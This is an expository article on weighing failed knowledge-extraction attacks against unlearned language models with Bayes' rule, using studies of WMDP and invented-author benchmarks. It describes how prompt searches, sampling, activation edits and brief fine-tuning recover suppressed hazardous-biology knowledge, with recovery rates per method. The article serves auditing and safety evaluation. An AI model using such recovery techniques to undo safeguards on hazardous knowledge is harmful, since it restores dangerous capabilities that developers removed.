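# Bayesian weighing of failed extraction attempts as evidence that a model lacks knowledge

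## Knowledge, suppression and failed extraction attempts

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge, or no longer shows it. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, when a model has absorbed private records, copyrighted text or dangerous technical material and training a new model without that material would cost too much. Auditors then test the model by trying to extract the knowledge. A successful attempt usually shows that the knowledge was still there. If every attempt fails, either the knowledge is gone or the attempts were too weak to find it. Auditors can weigh these two explanations using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

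Suppose a developer says that its model has unlearned hazardous biology, and an auditor runs several attacks that recover nothing. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reported a similar case, in which they did both the unlearning and the testing. They applied an unlearning method called CUT to Yi-34B, an open language model, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, where blind guessing scores 25%. They then tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the answers to one biology and one cybersecurity question. It did not succeed in 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50.

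These results should raise an auditor's confidence that the knowledge is gone. How much depends on how often such attacks fail on models that still hold the knowledge, and on how plausible removal was to begin with. Li and colleagues read their classifier results as a sign that CUT had done more than mask the information. Łucki and colleagues later attacked models that had unlearned the same benchmark's material. They edited the models' internal activity, which a prompt search does not edit. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack brought biology accuracy back to 64.7%, level with the 64.4% from before unlearning.

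### What it means for knowledge to be absent

Target knowledge is absent from a model if the model holds no more of it than a reference model, which is a comparable model that never learned it. Otherwise, the knowledge is present. Removal makes the knowledge absent, whereas suppression only stops the model from showing it, and an attacker can still recover it.

The comparison comes from the formal definition of unlearning. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and R everything else. Training involves randomness, so training on R yields a distribution of possible models, written L(Θ_R). Exact unlearning requires the distribution of updated models, L(Θ′), to equal it. Approximate unlearning asks only that

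Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance τ. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should cover nothing else. By their standard most work on hazardous knowledge is suppression, editing or obfuscation, because a policy about what the model should not say defines its goal, and no list of training documents does. The looser use of the word is probably too common to reverse. Their yardstick is still the right one.

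A model's failure to answer is not enough to show that it lacks the knowledge. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models that demonstrate this. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then retrained each from its starting point without 48 of those people to produce a reference model. For the suppressed version, Kaleem froze the lower layers of the model trained on all the people and ran unlearning only on the upper layers. The frozen layers compute exactly what they did before, so they still contain the facts by construction.

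The suppressed models and the reference did about equally badly when asked for the 48 birth cities. Kaleem measured the difference with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher under one model than another randomly chosen person does under the other; 0.5 means no difference. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 on questions, including rephrased ones, and between 0.65 and 1.00 on tests of the models' internals and of how fast they relearned. An auditor who only asked questions would have concluded that the facts were gone from models that still held all of them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes further between a small output, a readout that remains recoverable, and a weakened contribution inside the network, any of which can occur without the others.

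A model may also fail to answer because unlearning has broken it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, warn that a lower score on the forgotten material may reflect general damage. For example, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, report that one method lowered a model's biology score to exactly 25% and its score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10.

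Requiring "no trace in the weights" is too strict. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that never read the target material can still get some of the answers partly right from general knowledge, so requiring a score of zero would fail even a model perfectly retrained without that material. Refusing every question would bring a model's score to zero but move it further from the retrained model that serves as its reference.

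An extremely low score can itself be a trace of suppressed knowledge. In Kaleem's GPT-2 experiments, the reference model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or roughly 1 in 8,000. The suppressed models averaged −28 and −46, both below one in a trillion. Lack of training data about a person would not explain why the true birthplace scored so low. Some of the drop was general damage, since scores also fell for people whom no model had learned about, but scores for the forgotten answers fell further.

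Reference models are expensive to train. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, along with a matching model on unfiltered data. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and they deliberately erred towards removing too much. For most commercial models, nobody will pay for a second training run, so the auditor has to use an existing model as the reference and judge how comparable it is.

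### Attacks and probes

An attack changes one or more of four things.

- The prompt. The auditor rephrases the question, translates it, adds worked examples, or lets software search for wording that draws out an answer. This needs no more access than an ordinary user has. It also cannot be exhaustive: Che and colleagues note that there are more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour an auditor finds is only a lower bound on the worst there is.
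- The sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software draws from them. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing will rarely turn up in a single reply, but it has about a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 300 independent ones.
- The internal activations, meaning the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a text. The auditor adds a perturbation to them or cancels a particular direction in them, and leaves the weights as they were.
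- The weights. The auditor prunes some of them, stores them at lower precision, or trains the model a little further. Relearning is brief further training, on related text or sometimes on unrelated text, to see whether the old knowledge comes back.

Relearning needs the most care, because training can teach a model something new as well as revive something old. To tell these apart, Kaleem trained the model on half of the forgotten people, tested it on the other half, and compared the gain with the gain from training on people new to the model. Good answers about the untrained half are unlikely to have been newly taught.

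Probes read a model's internal states without changing the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict the correct answer from those states. Li and colleagues trained theirs on half of the test questions and scored it on the rest. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to its intermediate states to show what answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. A probe can be weighed as evidence like any other attack, with its accuracy as the recovery score.

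Probes and relearning can give different results for the same model. After Kaleem applied negative preference optimisation, a common unlearning method, to a Qwen model, probes identified the forgotten cities with 11% to 17% accuracy, close to the 10% on the reference. Yet the unlearned model relearned the facts much faster than the reference did, possibly because its weights were still near the ones that had encoded them. An auditor using only probes would have missed this knowledge, which counts as present under the definition above because the model holds more than its reference on one measure.

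### Multiple-choice tests and the chance level

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark of Li and colleagues, a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It is called a proxy because the questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge, and the developers removed the most sensitive items. The scoring software takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability.

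If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

Assuming that a model guesses evenly when it doesn't know the answer, Yi-34B knew about 68% of the biology answers before unlearning and 8% after. But a model without the knowledge may not guess evenly. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which the formula would count as knowing 28% of the answers. They therefore made two versions of the test that are less open to such shortcuts. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868. In the other, which has 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

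A floor of 25% is right only for a test without shortcuts. In general, the floor is the reference model's score on the same questions in the same format. Scores also vary by chance. On 868 questions, a blind guesser will 95% of the time score between about 22% and 28%, so a threshold of 26% would produce many false alarms.

### When an attempt counts as failed

A failed attempt is an attack whose recovery score stays below a threshold fixed beforehand. The score is the quantity the attack is meant to raise, such as WMDP accuracy after relearning or the share of sampled replies that contain the right answer. An auditor who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can classify almost any result as a failure or a success.

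In their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) impose the same condition and add that a model can pass only on valid, completed tests. A pass means that the attack failed. For each route by which knowledge might come back, they record separately whether the test was completed and whether the score stayed under the threshold, so untested routes are not counted as passes.

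A crashed run counts as an untested route. Software runs out of memory whether or not the model knows any virology, so the crash is no evidence either way. How to count a run that exhausts its budget depends on its planned length. A search that was planned for 2,500 steps and completed them is a failed 2,500-step attempt. But if the plan was 10,000 steps and the money ran out at 2,500, the auditor cannot report that the 10,000-step attack failed. The unfinished run carries at most the weight of a 2,500-step attack, and only if someone has measured how well an attack of that length works.

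Runs that finish normally but give wrong results do more harm. An early version of Kaleem's own software misaligned word positions whenever it processed prompts of different lengths together, and it gave no error message. A model that knew all the target facts scored 0.38 instead of 1.0, and on one prompt the probability of the correct answer fell from 99.9% to about 2%. An auditor using a threshold of 0.5 would have recorded the attempt as a failure. The obvious safeguard is to run the same attack first on a known-positive model, one that certainly holds the knowledge, and check that it succeeds.

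### What current benchmarks can establish

Shankar and colleagues sort the outcomes of unlearning into three levels:

1. Behavioral suppression: the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompts, though the knowledge may persist in its weights.
2. Representation-level attenuation: the knowledge is weaker inside the model, but an attacker may still recover part of it.
3. True forgetting: the model is equivalent, in its outputs and its internal states, to one trained from scratch without the material.

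Only true forgetting counts as absence. Suppressed and attenuated knowledge both count as present, so the split between present and absent is rather coarse. It puts a model that merely refuses to answer in the same class as a model that retains a faint remnant of the knowledge, though the remnant will usually be harder to find. None of the methods that Shankar and colleagues reviewed reliably achieved true forgetting.

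Benchmarks such as WMDP, when run with fixed prompts, measure behavior. A single recovery shows that unlearning failed, unless the attack taught or guessed the answer. Failed attempts cannot show that unlearning succeeded, because they cover only the routes that somebody tried. Shankar and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks can confirm failed unlearning but cannot certify success, and Xu and colleagues hold that passing a test is evidence of removal only for the routes, conditions and times tested.

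Failed extraction attempts cannot certify that a model lacks some knowledge, but they are still evidence of its absence, because a sound attack fails more often when the knowledge is absent than when it is present. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often, and it determines how much each failure should raise the probability an auditor assigns to the knowledge being absent.

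## How a failed attempt changes the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of absence are the probability that the knowledge is absent divided by the probability that it is present, so a 10% probability of absence means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

Suppose an attack fails. Writing P(absent | failure) for the probability of absence given that failure, Bayes' rule gives

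P(absent | failure) = P(failure | absent) × P(absent) / P(failure)

P(present | failure) = P(failure | present) × P(present) / P(failure).

Both lines contain P(failure), the overall chance that the attack fails. Dividing one line by the other cancels it:

P(absent | failure) / P(present | failure) = [P(absent) / P(present)] × [P(failure | absent) / P(failure | present)].

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

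Two properties of the attack fix that ratio. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the attack succeeds when the knowledge is present, so it fails on such a model with probability 1 − d. The false-recovery probability, f, is the chance that it appears to succeed when the knowledge is absent, perhaps through a lucky guess. The likelihood ratio for one failure is therefore

(1 − f)/(1 − d).

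Suppose 100 of 1,000 models that have gone through unlearning lack the knowledge. An attack with d = 0.9 and f = 0 fails on all 100 of them and on 90 of the 900 that still have it. Of these 190 failures, 100 come from models without the knowledge, so one failure raises the probability of absence from 10% to 53%. The formula gives the same result, since prior odds of 1/9 times a ratio of 10 equal 10/9. Here is the same calculation for weaker and stronger attacks, again with a prior of 10% and f = 0.

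| Detection probability d | Failures among the 900 models with the knowledge | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 855 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

All these inputs are assumed. In a real audit, somebody has to measure d and f, and the prior should come from the track record of the unlearning method.

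A failed attack multiplies the odds that the model lacks the knowledge by 1/(1 − d), where d is the probability that the attack would find the knowledge if the model had it. An attack with d = 0.05 would fail nineteen times out of twenty even if the model had the knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence. Even at d = 0.5, a failure only doubles the odds. Raising d from 0.05 to 0.5 makes an attack ten times as likely to find the knowledge but doesn't quite double the multiplier, whereas raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the multiplier tenfold because misses become ten times rarer. Small errors in d therefore matter most for strong attacks. With a 10% prior that the model lacks the knowledge, an auditor who believes d is 0.99 when it is really 0.95 will report a posterior of 92% instead of 69%.

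Since f cannot be negative, the likelihood ratio from a failure is at most 1/(1 − d). Raising the probability that the model lacks the knowledge from 10% to 95% with a single failure requires a ratio of 171, so the attack must find the knowledge at least 99.4% of the time when it is present. Starting from 50% requires a ratio of only 19, or a d of about 0.95. Auditors can do this calculation before running an attack, and will sometimes find that the one they have planned could not provide enough evidence.

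False recoveries make a failure less informative, though usually not by much. With d = 0.9, raising f from 0 to 0.1 lowers the ratio from 10 to 9. The loss is much larger when f is close to d. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same ratio to weigh failed attempts to make a model behave harmfully, and works through invented rates. At d = 0.9 and f = 0.85, the ratio is only 1.5. At d = f = 0.9, it is exactly 1, and the failure is no evidence. Relearning on text that contains the answers could come close to this. Kaur concludes that an attack's success rate is the wrong measure of its worth unless the rate on models without the problem is given alongside it.

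The ratio can also drop below 1. Kaleem's suppressed GPT-2 models gave the correct city a far lower probability than the reference model did, so an attack that only asks the question many times could succeed by luck more often on the reference model than on a model that still holds the facts. With f = 0.10 and d = 0.02, a failure lowers the probability that the knowledge is absent from 10% to 9.3%.

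### Weight of evidence

Several results mean several multiplications, and logarithms turn these into additions. The statistician I. J. Good, who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in wartime codebreaking, used the term "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces the term to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who had used it in 1878. Turing supplied the units. With logarithms to base 10 the unit is the ban, after the town of Banbury, where the codebreakers' worksheets were printed, and a tenth of it is a deciban. One failure thus has a weight of

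10 × log₁₀[(1 − f)/(1 − d)] decibans.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good states that the final log-odds equal the "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence". A prior of 10% is −9.5 decibans, and even odds are 0. Failures of the four attacks in the table add 0.2, 3, 10 and 20 decibans, so only the two strongest attacks can each bring an auditor past even odds. Good points out that the weights of several results can be added only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. The results of repeated attacks on one model often aren't independent.

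Good also thought that a deciban, a ratio of roughly 5/4, was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. This is a useful rule of thumb, not an experimental result. A failed attack carries about that weight when d = 0.2 and f = 0. A failed attack with d = 0.05 carries less than a quarter of a deciban, so auditors who notice themselves growing more confident after it are probably overreacting.

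### Why a success usually counts for more

A success multiplies the odds that the knowledge is absent by f/d, where f is the probability that the attack succeeds if the knowledge is absent and d is the probability that it succeeds if the knowledge is present. For a mediocre attack with d = 0.5 and f = 0.01, a failure roughly doubles the odds of absence, while a success divides them by 50. When f is exactly zero, one success proves that the knowledge is present, however weak the attack.

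That depends on f being small. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, describes a case in which it was not. The study used a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safety training, but a reading of the replies showed that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. *Agentic Security* estimates that the scorers shipped with most such tools have a hit rate of about 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.3, so an alarm only triples the odds that an attempt worked. If one attempt in ten works, three alarms in four are false.

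With d = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a failure would be the stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds of absence by 7, while a success only divides them by 3. In general, for any attack with d greater than f, a failure outweighs a success exactly when d + f is more than 1. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, derive the same threshold for tests of whether a drug is toxic, starting from even odds. They add that in many clinical and psychological tests, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Similarly, a success is stronger evidence than a failure for attacks with few false recoveries, unless d is very close to 1.

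Turing noticed that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1, which makes a good check on the arithmetic. If the model has the knowledge, the attack fails with probability 1 − d, giving a factor of (1 − f)/(1 − d) in favour of absence, and succeeds with probability d, giving a factor of f/d. The average is (1 − f) + f = 1. So an attack with d = 0.99 and f = 0 can mislead an auditor by a factor of 100, but only for one in a hundred of the models that have the knowledge.

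### The dispute over absence of evidence

This seems to contradict the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which the philosopher Elliott Sober argues is false if taken literally. He relies on the law of likelihood, under which a result favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In his main example, if finding a fossil intermediate in form between two living species would support the view that they share an ancestor, then searching and failing to find one must count against it, at least a little. The same mathematics applies to an audit. If d is greater than f, then 1 − f is greater than 1 − d, so a failure must favour absence. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that such evidence is usually slight.

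Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, reaches the same conclusion from Bayes' rule and explains when it fails. A lack of bear tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but not for someone who never looked or whose friend covers up every track. A blind attack is like looking for tracks that have been covered up, because a bug or the way the knowledge is hidden prevents it from succeeding on the model in question. Its d is no higher than its f, so its failure is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Stephens also notes that the argument gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

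In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) replies to Sober on how strong this evidence is. He grants that a failed search is some evidence, but suggests the slogan means that it is usually not *objective* evidence, meaning evidence whose strength everyone can agree on. In the simplest version of the fossil case, the question is only whether the intermediate creature existed. Scientists agree that a creature that never existed leaves no fossils, but not on the chance of missing the fossils of one that did, because that depends on where it lived, what ate it, how its remains might have survived and whether the expedition dug in the right place. So they can agree that the failed dig counts against the creature's existence and still be unable to decide whether it probably never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

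Strevens raises the objection that discoveries would be no more objective than failures. The chance of finding a fossil is one minus the chance of missing it, so if one is a matter of opinion, so is the other. He answers that false finds are impossible here, so a discovery is conclusive whatever the chance of making it was.

The same holds approximately for extraction attacks with a small f. Suppose that f is 0.001, the prior probability of absence is 10%, and auditors disagree about whether d is 0.1 or 0.9. They all put the probability of absence at about 0.1% or less after a success, but their answers range from 11% to 53% after a failure. Strevens also argues that when false finds do occur, the chances of fossilisation and discovery can appear in both probabilities and cancel out. That argument doesn't carry over well to audits, because false recoveries come from guessing or bad scoring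 rather than the route by which an attack reaches real knowledge, so auditors need a low f to agree about successes.

The two views therefore give different advice when d is only a guess. On Sober's view, the auditor should count the failure as evidence of absence, provided that d exceeds f, but should expect that evidence to be weak unless there is reason to think the attack is strong. The auditor can still use a guess in the calculation by averaging the chances of failure, not the ratios. Suppose the auditor thinks d is equally likely to be 0.9 or, if the attack is blind, 0. The chances of failure are then 0.1 and 1, which average to 0.55. With f = 0, the ratio is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Averaging the two ratios, 10 and 1, would give 5.5, which is about three times too high.

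On Strevens's reading, the result of that calculation reflects the auditor's beliefs as much as it reflects the model. A colleague who puts the chance of a blind attack at 10% instead of 50% gets a ratio of 5.3 from the same failure. If both start with a 10% probability that the knowledge is absent, the auditor ends at 17% and the colleague at 37%, and the attack result can't show which of them is right. Someone who insists on objective evidence would report only that the attack failed and that this makes absence more likely.

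Strevens presents this as an interpretation of the slogan and doesn't defend it. He calls it a rather extreme consequence that no amount of fruitless searching, short of searching everywhere, would ever count as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist. The doctrine is probably too strict for audits, because an auditor can test the attack on models known to have the knowledge. A palaeontologist can't do the equivalent, which would be to bury a known number of fossils and count how many the expedition digs up. The auditor's test replaces much of the guess with a measurement, though people may still disagree about whether those models hide the knowledge in the same way as the one being audited. Where nobody has made the measurement, Strevens's complaint is fair, and an honest report gives a range for d and the posterior at each end of it.

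Brewer raises a different objection in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* Geologists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. On the account above, such appeals carry almost no weight, but Brewer thinks they are justified because they prompt researchers to investigate the auxiliary assumptions around the hypothesis. An auditor can agree that it may be well worth finding out why a weak attack failed, and still count the failure as only a fraction of a deciban of evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

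### How people weigh negative evidence

Logic textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, as in the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet people readily accept that a drug is safe because trials found no side effects. Hahn and colleagues think the two arguments differ in the probabilities involved, not in their form, and they ran two experiments to see whether people judge such arguments by those probabilities.

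In their first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. In each dialogue, one character held a view and another offered a reason to be surer of it. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the first character should now be. The researchers varied whether the argument was positive or negative, how reliable its source was, and how convinced the character was at the start. All three factors shifted the ratings in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but by very different amounts. Ratings averaged 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones, while positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. Starting conviction changed the average by only 0.15.

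These dialogues are quite different from a failed search, because the negative versions argued that something was not the case and did not report that somebody had looked and found nothing. An earlier experiment in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) was more similar. It varied the amount of evidence between one study and fifty, and participants found the larger amount more convincing.

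Hahn and colleagues' second experiment tested what people infer when a record doesn't mention something. A railway timetable lists every stop, so if Hatfield isn't on it, the train doesn't stop there. A newspaper archive that never mentions a secret treaty is much weaker evidence that no treaty exists. The 72 participants judged arguments about a timetable, an archive, a library catalogue and hospital notes. Each saw one version of each topic, in which the record either stated something or failed to state it. Arguments from a missing statement always scored lower than the argument that something exists because the record says so, but the size of the gap depended on the topic.

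The absence of a statement could even support the conclusion that something exists, and the ghost argument has the same form. Participants gave an average rating of 6.16 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing, but only 4.0 to the inference that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was there. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts (in audit terms, d is low) and because ghosts were improbable to begin with (the prior is unfavourable).

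So people seem to respond to roughly the right things, but ratings out of ten cannot show whether they respond by the right amount. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) made a more exact comparison in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*. They asked 325 people what to conclude when a politician ignores a question about whether a tax policy worked, and collected starting assumptions from 49 others. A Bayesian model using those assumptions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across eight versions of the story. The fit is close, but it covers only eight averages, and individual judgments may be much noisier. Judging a silent politician's motives is also a more familiar task than estimating the miss rate of a search through a neural network.

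Participants in all these studies had an advantage over most readers of an audit, because the materials pointed out what was missing. Without such help, people notice what is present more readily than what is absent. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and *Making Absence Visible* (2026) describes it as well documented. Readers of an audit easily notice a long list of failed attacks. They are less likely to notice that the audit omits the rate at which each attack succeeds on a model that has the knowledge, which almost no laboratory reports, according to Kaur.

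## How often attacks fail when the knowledge is still present

An auditor estimates the detection probability, d, by running the attack on known-positive models and counting the successes. If it succeeds on s of n models, the obvious estimate is s/n, but this is unsafe when n is small. Three successes out of three would give d = 1, and a failure on the next model would then prove that the knowledge was gone. A common remedy is to start from a uniform prior on d, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. The probability of success on another model of the same kind is then

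(s + 1)/(n + 2),

which is Laplace's rule of succession. With f = 0, a failure on that model has a likelihood ratio of (n + 2)/(n − s + 1).

If an attack succeeds on all n known-positive models, the ratio is still only n + 2, so the number of these models limits how much evidence one failure can provide. Raising a 10% probability of absence to 95% takes a ratio of 171, which requires 169 known-positive models without a miss. An auditor who starts from a more optimistic prior needs fewer models but has to justify that prior.

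In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built 30 known-positive models by training small Llama models on facts about invented authors, presented as biographies, questions and answers, or paraphrases. They trained another 30 on similar text without those facts. They then scored all the models on 12 measures of knowledge and chose the threshold for each measure that sorted the models most accurately. The share of the 30 known-positive models above that threshold estimates d. If it were 30 out of 30, a failure would have a ratio of 32 and would raise a 10% probability of absence to 78%. Dorna and colleagues report AUROC rather than this share, and it ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) later reused the design to compare 20 measures.

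None of those 30 models had gone through unlearning, though, so the results show how well each measure detects knowledge that nobody has tried to hide. On an unlearned model, d will usually be lower. An estimate of d applies only to the attack, budget, threshold and type of model used to produce it, and changing any of the four can change d a lot.

### Recovery after eight unlearning methods

The most useful published data on unlearned models come from Che and colleagues. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They ran 11 attacks on each model, five that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

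The checkpoint reported for each method is the one that best combined a low biology score with intact general ability. The original model scored 70% on WMDP biology.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
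| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Suppose that all eight models still hold the knowledge and that an attack succeeds if it raises accuracy by at least 10 points. The best prompt attack succeeded on one model, ELM, and the best tampering attack succeeded on seven. With a uniform prior, the estimated probability that an attack succeeds when the knowledge is present (d) is 2/10 for the prompt attack and 8/10 for the tampering attack, so the probabilities of failure are 0.8 and 0.2. If an attack never succeeds when the knowledge is absent (f = 0), the likelihood ratios are 1.25 and 5. If the starting probability that the knowledge is absent is 10%, a failure of the best prompt attack raises it to 12%, and a failure of the best tampering attack raises it to 36%.

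These figures depend heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum gain that counts as success | Prompt attacks: successes | Absence after failure | Tampering attacks: successes | Absence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 of 8 | 16% | 8 of 8 | 53% |
| 10 points | 1 of 8 | 12% | 7 of 8 | 36% |
| 35 points | 0 of 8 | 11% | 4 of 8 | 18% |

A low threshold looks attractive here partly because the calculation sets f to zero. In practice, small gains also arise by chance.

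With only eight models, a single one can change the estimate a lot. In their table, Che and colleagues list a gain of 8 points for the best tampering attack on TAR, but they write in the text that one of nine fine-tuning attacks on it gained more than 10. If the text is right, tampering succeeded on all eight models, the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 10, and the probability that the knowledge is absent after a failed attack rises from 36% to 53%.

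The estimates also describe groups of attacks. "Best prompt attack" means the best of five, so the ratio of 1.25 applies to an auditor who ran all five and saw all of them fail. Someone who ran only one has even less evidence. It is safer to treat the 65 checkpoints as a sample of eight, because the eight checkpoints from one training run resemble each other and all 65 descend from the same original model.

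Two design choices probably affected d for the prompt attacks. The first was to look for wordings that would work on every question, so that a success would reflect knowledge and not a prompt that forces a particular answer. This keeps f low, but wordings tailored to each question might have recovered more. The second was to leave out translated prompts and prompts with very many worked examples, because both consistently failed. An audit that listed them as additional failed attempts would look more thorough without containing more evidence, since they also fail on models whose knowledge can be recovered by fine-tuning.

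Tampering did not need more compute than prompt searches to succeed. The gradient-guided prompt searches ran the model forward up to 25,600 times, while no fine-tuning attack took more than 50 training steps. One fine-tuning attack took a single step, on 64 texts about non-hazardous biology, and raised accuracy by over 25 points on six of the eight methods. Those texts probably did not teach the model the hazardous answers.

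### Newer measurements

Later studies show how much d varies with the budget. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) attacked small Llama models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. It compared asking each of 400 questions once, sampling up to 1,000 replies, and running an adaptive search, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompts that come closest to the hidden answer. Here are the shares of answers recovered from four of the seven models.

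| Unlearning method | One plain question | 1,000 samples | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2% | 45% | 60% |
| NPO | 5% | 19% | 36% |
| IdkDPO | 0% | 5% | 22% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 8% |

These rates are per fact, not per model, so they suit an auditor checking whether one particular fact is gone. If all the facts are still present and f = 0, failing to extract a fact in 1,000 samples has a ratio of 1.8 for SimNPO and 1.02 for GradDiff. With the same attack and number of samples, failure is therefore modest evidence that the fact is gone for SimNPO and almost no evidence for GradDiff.

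The adaptive search is harder to interpret because it uses the hidden answer as feedback. Rybak and colleagues report that it recovered up to 93% of the answers on a sample of WMDP biology questions. But with only four choices per question, the search may find wording that steers the model towards the correct one even if the model has no knowledge of biology, so part of that 93% could be false recovery.

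Translation also did poorly in a newer test, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), where only 2.95% of replies in seven non-English languages revealed enough of the forgotten answer to count as a leak. If d is about 0.03, a failed attack by translation raises the probability that the knowledge is absent from 10% to 10.3%.

The training data used for relearning matter as well. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, applied seven unlearning methods to facts about celebrities in two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. They then retrained each model either on some of the forgotten facts, testing it on the rest, or on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with them. Guessing would score about a third on these questions, so a threshold of 40% is reasonable. The numbers of models that passed it were:

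| Retraining data | Llama-3.2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the forgotten facts | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 30% of the forgotten facts | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Unrelated instructions | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

An auditor could record all of these attacks as "fine-tuning". Under the same assumptions as before, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 for Qwen after retraining on 30% of the facts, and 1.1 for Llama after retraining on unrelated instructions. Yang and colleagues call recovery from unrelated data a serious weakness of existing methods, but most of the scores after such retraining are no better than guessing.

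### Deciding which models still hold the knowledge

All these calculations assume that the attacked models still hold what they were meant to forget. If only a share π of them do, the recovery rate r is a mixture:

r = πd + (1 − π)f.

With f = 0, this gives d = r/π, so the recovery rate understates d whenever some of the models have lost the knowledge. But π is unknown, and if there were a reliable way to tell which unlearned models still held the knowledge, the audit would be unnecessary.

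Counting a model as positive only if some attack has recovered the knowledge from it makes the estimate of d circular. Suppose 100 unlearned models all still hold the knowledge and fine-tuning recovers it from 60, so its true d is 0.6. A researcher who labels only those 60 as positive will find that fine-tuning works on every known-positive model and conclude that d is close to 1. The next time fine-tuning fails, the researcher will be almost certain that the knowledge is gone, although fine-tuning misses it 40% of the time.

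The same labels can make other attacks look stronger too. If a prompt attack succeeds on 12 of the 60 models that fine-tuning exposed and on none of the other 40, its true d is 0.12, but its d among the labelled models is 0.2. The more the two attacks tend to succeed on the same models, the larger the bias.

The calculation from Che and colleagues' data avoids the crudest form of this mistake by counting TAR as still having the knowledge, even though tampering barely changed its results. But there is no independent proof that TAR has it. If TAR had lost the knowledge, the best tampering attack would have succeeded on seven out of seven models, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and a failed attack would raise the probability that a model lacks the knowledge from 10% to 50% instead of to 36%.

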